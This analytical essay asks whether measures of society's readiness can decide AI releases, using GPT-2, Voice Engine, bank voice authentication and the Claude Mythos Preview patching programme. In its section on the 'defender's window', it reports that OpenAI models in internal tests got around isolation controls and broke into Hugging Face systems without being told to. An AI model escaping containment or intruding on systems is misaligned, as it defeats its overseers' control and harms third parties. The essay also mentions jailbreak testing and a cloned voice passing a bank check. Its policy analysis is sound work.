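The first Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, around the time the Covid-19 pandemic began. It combined answers to 140 questions in six categories, and its developers consulted a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries, according to the GHS Index's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*. The United States scored highest, at 83.5 out of 100, and the average was 40.2.

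Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared the scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The Index's correlation with deaths was +0.31, but it should have been clearly negative if better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. The share of people over 65 did predict deaths, and each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The Index also did little to predict how soon a country would detect its first case, which depended mainly on air travel from China. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the Index had failed.

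These early comparisons had two serious flaws. Countries with high scores tend to be richer, so they tested more people and recorded more of their deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both in data from 183 countries. Instead of recorded Covid-19 deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times. They then adjusted for age by calculating

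**ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate**

Suppose an old country and a young one each have 10,000 excess deaths. If the American rates predict 20,000 deaths in the old country and 5,000 in the young one, the ratios of actual to predicted deaths are 0.5 and 2, so the old country did much better.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the Index and excess death rates was +0.11 and not statistically significant. Afterwards it was −0.39, and the link remained when the researchers adjusted for national income. They mainly used the 2021 edition, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found a similar shift. A score ten points higher on the Index was associated with about 3% more reported deaths after 300 days,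 but correcting for missing data and age changed this to about 10% fewer deaths.

The date of the comparison can even reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with recorded death rates in major European Union countries and the UK. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

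The early finding that prepared countries did worse was probably an artefact, but the evidence that the Index predicts success is also shaky. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared. They note that these alternatives rely more on reported deaths. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 edition of the Index, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

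*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful link across 177 countries between the Index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Its adjustments for age and under-reporting used figures from the same institute as Ledesma's main analysis, but it analysed the two outcomes separately and adjusted for more factors, including obesity and air pollution, which may explain some of the disagreement. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections.

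*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the Index sometimes seems to work. Across 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was weaker and mostly not statistically significant. Advanced economies averaged 58 points on the Index and emerging ones 47, so the score may have worked mainly as a rough measure of development. However, each group had so few countries that the study could have missed a modest effect.

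The United States shows how a high total can hide an important weakness. Its Covid-19 ratio in Ledesma's analysis was worse than those of 40 of the 57 high-income countries. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* had noted in April 2020 that the country scored zero for public confidence in government. Strong scores on other measures had kept it in first place in the Index.

### Why a general score cannot show adaptation

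A general readiness score can still be informative about resilience. In Ledesma's analysis, the category most strongly linked to lower mortality covers political, social and economic conditions, including government effectiveness. Countries with competent institutions and money to spend are probably better at recognising and responding to each new AI risk. The separate components can also reveal specific gaps, such as Australia's lack of a rule on DNA orders, without being combined into a total.

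A rise in the score is harder to interpret. NTI, a non-profit that helped create the GHS Index, announced in 2026 that Africa was "nearly 30% more prepared" than five years earlier, according to a similar index. The Covid-19 studies give no reason to expect 30% fewer deaths in the next epidemic.

A country can adapt to one AI capability without any change in its general readiness score. Suppose its firms start calling back to confirm payment requests, and the success rate of fraud with cloned voices falls from 10% to 2%. The country has adapted to voice cloning, but a score based on hospital beds, stockpiles and the number of software developers would stay the same. A neighbour could raise its score by building hospitals and training developers, even if its firms still pay callers whose voices they recognise without checking who they are.

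The score also stays the same when the capability changes. If a new voice model makes fraud twice as likely to succeed, a society is in more danger the same day, but its readiness score does not fall. Anyone who wanted to make the score a condition for releasing the model would also need to test how well people and firms cope with that model.

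## How society's readiness figured in the releases of GPT-2 and Voice Engine

OpenAI has twice given society's readiness as one of its reasons for holding back a model, first with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and then with Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model previewed in 2024. Both times it named signals it was watching or changes it wanted, but it never specified how much of any of them would be enough.

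### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 could continue almost any text that a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and warned that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and released the smallest first.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between GPT-2 releases would let OpenAI study the risks of each model size before releasing the next, and let other researchers work on countermeasures. The gaps would also give the public time to get used to reading everything with slightly more suspicion. This is an odd goal, since people who mistrust everything a little more have changed their response bias without improving their discernment.

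| Release | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Cornell University, one of four research partners that got early access to the larger models. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate GPT-2's news stories for clarity, accuracy and believability. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the overall story seemed plausible.

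A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors identify text from models retrained in this way, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but this talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November it had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

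### The detector and the decision

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that a detector of AI-generated text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of text in real use, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. Three months later it released the full GPT-2 model with a detector that was about 95% accurate.

The researchers built the detector by training RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text instead of writing it, to separate GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. They tested their detectors on 5,000 texts of each kind. A detector that is 95% accurate makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 texts, compared with one mistake for a detector that is 99.9% accurate. Where synthetic text is rare, most of the texts flagged by the 95% detector would be human-written. Accuracy also fell below about 90% for texts shorter than roughly 70 words, which include many social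 media posts.

OpenAI conceded in November that 95% was too low for the detector to be used alone. It recommended adding human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. Middlebury's results partly support this. An older detector missed most of the propaganda from the retrained models but hardly ever flagged human writing, so even one or two flags per hundred posts from the same network would be good reason to suspect a campaign, though the detector couldn't settle who wrote any single post.

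OpenAI said it released the full model anyway mainly because the model's credibility score was only slightly higher than that of the version already public, and because there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that others had released larger language models since August, and that it wanted to complete its plan as a test case for future developers.

The decision was defensible and broke no promise, because OpenAI had never made 99.9% a condition of release. It had said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change its plans, without saying which findings or how much use. This left OpenAI free to interpret the evidence either way. In August, one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones from the New York Times (72% versus 83%), and OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. In November, the largest model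 scored higher than any earlier version, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the model, because the increase was small.

A comparison with only the previous step can also hide a larger change. The last step added 0.19 points, but the last two together added 0.84. And Solaiman and colleagues report that the full model's advantage lay mostly in its best texts rather than its average ones, which would matter to a propagandist who generates twenty stories and publishes the best. (In an earlier round with hand-picked stories, though, the two largest models did about equally well.)

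More importantly, most of these signals did not measure adaptation. Credibility scores for different models show how capable the models are, and forum posts show whether people want to misuse them. Only detector accuracy measured society's defences, and it was well below what OpenAI had said was needed. To find out whether readers had adapted, Cornell would have had to show the same GPT-2 stories, mixed with real ones, to new groups of readers in February and again in November.

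A binding 99.9% detection threshold might have been worse than having no threshold. In Epoch AI's tests, the detectors of June 2026 still missed 10–18% of AI text that imitated a particular author's style. A developer that required 99.9% detection for every kind of text would not yet have released its first language model, even though its competitors' models were in general use.

### Four changes for cloned voices

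Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it from September 2023 to give ChatGPT a few preset voices, for which it hired actors. It withheld the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice. In March 2024 it announced that a small group of partners was testing that ability. One of them, a hospital research institute, had used the sound from an old school video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

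In OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company said it had not decided whether to release the model widely, and encouraged four changes in society:

- Banks and others should phase out voice authentication for access to accounts and sensitive information.
- Policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including that it can deceive.
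- Developers and platforms should speed up techniques for tracking where audio and video come from.

OpenAI repeated the list that June in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), where it called the four changes goals. It set no measure, deadline or threshold for them either time, and it did not promise to release the model once they had happened or to withhold it until then. It's hard to say when a society has "explored" a policy or educated its public. The change at banks is the easiest to check, because it is complete when no bank accepts a caller's voice as proof of identity.

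### Do banks still accept a voiceprint?

Voice authentication works roughly as the Irish bank AIB's *What is Voice ID?* describes. The customer says "My Voice is my Password", and software measures more than 100 characteristics of the voice, such as pitch and rhythm, and stores them as a voiceprint. When someone later calls and says the phrase, the software calculates how closely their voice matches the voiceprint.

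Banks had good reason to worry about cloned voices before OpenAI raised the issue. In early 2023, a journalist used a voice clone from a free ElevenLabs service to get past the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. That November, the consultant Woolham (2023) wrote in *Is deepfake technology shifting the gold standard of authentication?* that banks had widely adopted voice authentication. He cited a University of Waterloo study in which cloned voices defeated leading systems within six attempts, but he recommended extra checks rather than abandoning voice authentication.

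Nobody seems to have published a count of the banks that still accept a voiceprint, or of those that accept it without any other proof. The evidence is mixed. Two months after OpenAI's appeal, Bank of Ireland announced plans to introduce voice authentication as part of a €34 million upgrade (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). AIB's offer was still online in August 2026, on an undated page. In March 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, issued a standard for the method, *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition*, which presents it as a way to fight fraud.

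In July 2025, sixteen months after OpenAI had called for an end to the practice, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions "apparently" still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said AI had "fully defeated" the method, according to *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Because Altman said "apparently", his remark is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

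Some suppliers have left the voice authentication business. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end date for its caller authentication service, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Mitchell (2025) reports in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* that Google had removed its product from its website the previous summer and that Microsoft was letting the once dominant Nuance system fade. A consultant whom Mitchell interviewed said that the market was small and needed more hands-on service than these companies like to provide, and that synthetic speech increased the risk to their reputations. Because cloned voices were only one of several reasons, the exits cannot simply be counted as adaptation to them. Specialist firms still sell voice authentication.

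Most banks that have changed their procedures seem to have kept voice authentication and added other checks. In summer 2025, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* described pairing a voice with a PIN or security question, and using software that monitors how customers type. The magazine surveyed 125 executives from banks, credit unions and payment firms. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and adjusted their processes, 47% were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan.

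A year later, the American Bankers Association gave the Senate a similar account. In *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), its head of fraud policy lists checks on the customer's device and behaviour, confirmation through a second channel and review by staff, and says that no single deepfake detector can solve the problem. That fits with the finding in *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) that voice detectors lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls because of noise and compression. Both authors work for a company that sells fraud detection, so they have no obvious reason to play down what such tools can do.

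The extra checks matter more than whether a bank has dropped voiceprints. In an invented example, a cloned voice passes a bank's check half the time, and thieves know the PINs of 5% of customers. If the bank accepts a voice alone, half of all attempts succeed. If it requires both, only 2.5% do. A second bank that replaces the voice check with a security question that thieves can answer for 30% of customers has done exactly what OpenAI asked, yet 30% of attempts succeed. (The 2.5% assumes that the two weaknesses are unrelated. In practice, a thief who phones a customer might obtain both the PIN and a sample of the voice.)

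The Better Identity Coalition's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks* recommends stronger replacements, namely passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on the customer's device) and digital driving licences. The coalition worked with the American Bankers Association and regulators on guidance for banks. The coalition reports that smaller firms often lack the money and expertise to respond, and that banks want updated or clearer rules from regulators before they rely on the new tools. So part of the delay has little to do with whether banks know about cloned voices.

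A regulator could settle the question by asking each bank, in a short yearly survey, what share of its phone customers can move money or change their contact details after a voice match alone.

### The official fraud figures

Impersonation fraud has risen, though it might be expected to fall if banks had adapted to cloned voices. Benda cites a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large American banks, in which 14 banks identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025. That was 150% more than in 2024, which implies about 10,500 each that year.

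This increase is concerning, but we can learn little from it about voiceprints. Voiceprints protect a bank against criminals who pose as its customers, whereas in a bank-impersonation scam the criminal poses as the bank. The survey also counts scams whether or not they involved AI, and banks that look harder for scams will find more of them.

According to Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints, for 2025, recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses were under 5% of the more than $20 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime. Excluding investment scams, AI-related losses were about $260 million, including losses to scams that used AI clones of relatives and executives.

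Qasim, who examines banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, thinks the figure is probably too low, because victims have to recognise that AI was involved. Many also never tell the government. NASCUS's *Banks See $68 Billion In Scam Losses Washington Misses* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of 5,173 American adults, in which victims had reported only 13% of scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission. More than half of their reports went to a bank or another financial institution. Banks therefore have much better data than the FBI, but little of it reaches the national systems.

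None of these sources reports how often thieves used a cloned voice to pass a bank's phone check. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Survey* (2026) found a notable rise in account takeovers, but attributes it to stolen or compromised credentials. If stealing passwords and codes is easier than cloning a voice, removing voiceprints could leave total losses almost unchanged.

### Custom Voices and what the delay achieved

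In December 2025, twenty-one months after the preview, OpenAI announced broader access to Custom Voices, which lets a company give its phone agent or app a particular person's voice. To ensure safe use, OpenAI offered it only to "eligible customers", who had to go through its sales staff, according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025).

OpenAI's 2026 documentation describes a second check: the speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects the request if the voice in the sample doesn't match. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. Any OpenAI API customer can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

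These are capability-modifying interventions, and they resemble one of the safeguards that OpenAI wanted in 2024 for any broad release, a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part. But the company does not appear to have published any assessment of whether the four changes in society had happened, either with the December announcement or in the documentation. Limited access with consent checks may well be safe enough without those changes, but in that case society's readiness did not decide the release.

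An assessment of society's readiness for voice cloning would have been mixed at best. Banks had only partly phased out voice authentication. In Müller and Choong's tests, listeners had become worse at telling cloned from real speech between 2021 and 2026. The European Union now requires providers to mark synthetic audio, but provenance labels do little to help someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone.

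The delay could not have kept voice cloning away from criminals, because ElevenLabs had offered it free more than a year before the preview. By April 2026 xAI and Microsoft were also selling voice services to developers, according to Biometric Update's *Voice AI expands attack surface for speaker biometrics as APIs proliferate*. Altman said in 2025 that the technology existed whether or not OpenAI released it, and that some bad actor would release it. In Toner's terms, most of the adaptation buffer for cloned voices had passed before OpenAI asked anyone to use that time to prepare.

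By August 2019, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. By holding back its own, OpenAI may have delayed public access to a model of that size by some months, but there is no sign that society used the time to build an adequate defence.

Delaying Voice Engine may have had two smaller benefits. It kept one more convincing and possibly cheaper tool off the open market while OpenAI developed its consent checks. It also made the company's warning to banks harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was holding back its own product. Whether any bank changed its procedures in response is unknown, and the journalist's break-in at Lloyds had already shown banks the same risk. Meanwhile, people with legitimate uses for the model, such as patients who had lost their voices, had to find a rival service or go without.

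## Software patching and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI could warn banks about cloned voices, but it could not change their phone procedures for them. With software, the dangerous capability can also help with repairs, because a model that finds security flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Whether this made anyone safer depends on what happens to the flaws once they are found.

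### From a flaw to an installed fix

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets outsiders do something they shouldn't, such as read private files. Someone has to find the flaw, verify that it is real and serious, and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write and publish a fix, called a patch. The patch protects users only after they install it. Until then, they may be in more danger than before its release, because attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch.

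Three measures cover most of this process:

- **Time to patch** is the number of days from the report to the release of a patch.
- **Time to exploitation** is the number of days from the release of the patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attackers came first.
- **Patch adoption** is the share of affected machines that have the patch a given number of days after its release.

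Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported in 2022 that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021. According to the security firm Mandiant, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that 8% were still open after a year.

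These figures cover different sets of flaws, so they can't be directly subtracted from each other. Mandiant's average also leaves out the large majority of flaws, which nobody ever exploits. But the figures show why patch adoption is of little use as an indicator without the time to exploitation. A firm that always installs patches after 30 days is usually protected in time if attackers typically need 63 days, but it is exposed for 25 days if they need only five.

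AI could shorten the time to exploitation further. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Real attackers also have to choose a target and reach it, but this laboratory result suggests that writing the attack will no longer delay them for long.

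### Disclosure deadlines

Software security already times the publication of dangerous knowledge to the progress of defenders. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero gives them 90 days. If the maintainers release a patch within that time, Project Zero waits 30 more days so that users can install it. If they miss the deadline, Project Zero normally publishes anyway, so that a slow company can't keep the flaw from its customers indefinitely.

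Project Zero's 30-day period is a guess at how long users take to install a patch. Project Zero does not check how many users have installed it before publishing, and in Verizon's data most organisations would still have been exposed after 30 days.

There is fairly good evidence that the prospect of publication makes software companies work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that companies were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once a flaw was public. Project Zero's figures also support this, since companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to patch fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, but the 90-day deadline was already in force in 2018, so something else must explain at least part of that improvement.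 Neither source shows that deadlines make users install patches sooner.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

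Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

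The programmer Willison (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*) thinks Anthropic's caution was warranted, though he notes that a developer also advertises its model by calling it too dangerous to release. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a recent repair to code of about that age in OpenBSD's public records.

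### Thousands of findings and 75 patches

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The report gave no total for how many of these the partners had verified or fixed. Some partners had moved fast. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

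Anthropic did publish a step-by-step count for a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
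| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was right about most of the flaws that people checked. Just over 90% were real, although only 62% were as serious as it had estimated. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. (The 530 reports don't all come from the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked for findings that nobody had checked, and about 175 of those were high or critical by the model's own estimate.)

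Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low figure. Most reports were still early in their 90-day period. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably left out some patches. Maintainers were also already overworked.

Anthropic therefore argues that the bottleneck in software security has moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them. A model can scan code continuously, but a person has to reproduce each flaw, write it up, and design a patch that doesn't break something else. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had described the same problem before Glasswing began. Willison quotes him as saying that he was spending hours a day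 on security reports, many of them really good.

Anthropic has an interest in reporting a glut of findings, since it reflects well on its model. But OpenAI, its main competitor, also wrote in June that defenders were overwhelmed by the number of flaws found, and it started a project to help open-source maintainers turn findings into fixes.

Companies can patch flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to write to a volunteer and wait for a fix. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, a scanning product. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale and is weaker than Mythos Preview.

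### Why the number of flaws found is misleading

The number of flaws found mostly measures how good the search tool is and how heavily people use it. In a hypothetical example, maintainers receive and fix ten reports a week. A new model raises the number of reports to 100 a week, and the maintainers work harder and fix 15, so the backlog of known, unfixed flaws grows by 85 a week. A later fall in findings would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the code has fewer flaws or that people have stopped looking.

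Raw findings also contain duplicates and mistakes. OpenAI had AI agents search its own systems for flaws in a company-wide effort involving more than 250 people. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that 37% of the findings were duplicates and that the company's agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings in a running system.

The number of patches is a better indicator, but it doesn't measure installation. OpenAI's follow-up checks found a gap between the patches its engineers had approved and those running across its machines. OpenAI is well funded and controls all its own computers, so the gap is presumably much wider for open-source software that millions of strangers use. Anthropic's figure of 75 is the number of patches that maintainers released, so it doesn't measure how many users those patches protect.

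Anthropic also reports that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That is shorter than Project Zero's 52 days, but if the average covers only patched flaws, it is too low, because the quickest patches arrive first and the other 455 flaws had none yet. It would be fairer to track every flaw reported in a given month, such as May, and publish the share patched after 30, 60 and 90 days. Publishing the share of machines with the patch installed on the same dates would also show how widely the patches had reached users.

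### How access widened

Anthropic extended access to Mythos-level models in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Main reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Fix critical software before such models spread |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Rivals would have such models in 6 to 12 months |
| 9 June | The public, with hacking abilities blocked (Claude Fable 5) | New safeguards |
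| 21 August | Business customers, to scan their own code | Users receive findings and patches, with no direct access to the model |
| 6 October | Vetted security professionals, in three tiers | Defenders need the strongest tools |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which at first went only to Glasswing partners, lacks those restrictions. Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 publicly by saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", rather than by arguing that enough software had been patched.

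This was consistent with what Anthropic had said in April, that wider access would depend on safeguards. But only a week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders can't tell what standard they had to meet. Outside testing gave some evidence that they worked. A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

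Anthropic interrupted the expansion of access in June, when it suspended both models because of a US export-control directive, and later restored them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*.

Rivals' models are a better explanation for the hurry and the expansion of Glasswing than for the release of Fable 5. Progress in patching does not seem to have decided any of the steps. On 8 October, four months after the public release, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic did not say what reduction would be sufficient.

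Releasing Fable 5 before the patching was finished is defensible because its safeguards kept the model's hacking abilities from the public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the company's newer public models still blocked most security work in October. The patches matter most if those safeguards fail or if another developer releases a similar model without safeguards.

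### OpenAI's "defender's window"

In its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI described the lead of democratic countries in AI hacking ability as temporary and asked how they could turn it into a lasting defensive advantage. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published on 21 October, calls this period the "defender's window" and defines it as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. The idea resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, applied only to cybersecurity.

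The blueprint recommends that governments require developers, companies that run AI models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also recommends investment in modern defences and stronger public institutions. Part of its argument is based on an accident at OpenAI itself. During internal tests with some safeguards off, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A staged release would not prevent this kind of damage, because a model can cause it before its developer releases it.

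How long the window lasts depends on downloadable models. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that several companies had released downloadable models whose hacking abilities were only a few months behind the best. That lead is shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected in June, although Anthropic was estimating when rivals would match Mythos Preview in particular.

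The ordinary disclosure schedule allows 90 days for the patch and 30 for installation, so a flaw can take 120 days to deal with, not counting the time to verify it or the extra time some users need to install the patch. A six-month lead would leave defenders about two months to spare, but a three-month lead would end before the schedule did, so they would have to patch much faster than they are used to.

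The window closes when attackers catch up, whether or not defenders have finished patching. OpenAI's phrase describes how much time is left, but judging how well defenders have used that time would require measuring patching.

### Who got access late and who patches last

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a programme that limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. This description leaves out the 40 or so smaller recipients, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare and communications had been poorly represented among the first partners. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 groups had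 access at that point and that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the selection covers the organisations most at risk.

According to the trade publication TechInformed, OpenAI's April plan proposed giving vetted defenders wider access under tighter controls, rather than limiting access to a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI was competing for the same customers, but its implied criticism of such a narrow release has some merit.

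A good argument for starting with a few organisations is that a repair to Linux or Amazon's cloud service can protect everyone who uses it, including people outside Glasswing, while each additional organisation is another place from which the model could leak. But this argument works only for shared software whose users install the patches. A hospital with an old version of Windows or a custom booking system gains much less.

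The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed that a released patch does not protect hospitals until they install it. Microsoft had published the patch almost two months earlier, yet the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported but did not have the patch installed.

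Hospitals patch slowly partly because they can't easily switch off equipment that patients depend on. Small firms often have no security staff. TechInformed reports that hospitals, schools, water utilities and local governments often can't run advanced security models themselves, so free access alone may not help them much. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun offering these groups help. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting with services such as water and electricity. In *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic has offered models and technical support to more than half of the American states. Anthropic concedes in the same article that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

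Averages can hide these groups. Suppose 10,000 machines need a patch, 500 of them in hospitals. If 9,400 of the other machines have it but only 100 of the hospital ones do, adoption is 95% overall and 20% in hospitals. Anyone who uses patch adoption to judge readiness should report it separately for the slowest groups.

Devices that nobody maintains are even worse off. If the maker of an old router or medical scanner has gone out of business or ended support, a model may find a flaw in minutes, but usually nobody is there to patch it. The owner has to replace the device, disconnect it, or put some other protection in front of it, and a count of patches would not include any of these.

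## How a readiness test could decide a release date

Anthropic has not said how much patching would be enough, and OpenAI set no threshold for GPT-2 or Voice Engine. A release gate is a rule that sets a threshold in advance and allows the next step of a release only when stated conditions are met. In a readiness test, those conditions concern how well society copes with the capability. The United States wrote such a test into law in 1997 for the switch to digital television, and people argued for years about who counted as ready.

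### The parts of a release gate

Here is a possible gate for a tool that can clone anyone's voice. All the figures are invented:

| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Cloning any voice from 15 seconds of sound; thieves who pose as bank customers or company bosses |
| Indicators | Share of bank customers whose money a caller can move after a voice match alone; share of clerks who call back before paying, in unannounced tests |
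| Thresholds | Below 1% for the first and above 90% for the second, at small banks and firms as well as large ones |
| Who measures | The bank regulator, with testers whom the developer does not pay |
| What opens | Step 1: a thousand vetted customers. Step 2: anyone with a verified identity. Step 3: a model that people can download |
| What reverses it | If losses per thousand users double within three months, the developer goes back a step |
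| Latest date | Twelve months after the first test, the regulator must open step 2 or publish its reasons for refusing |

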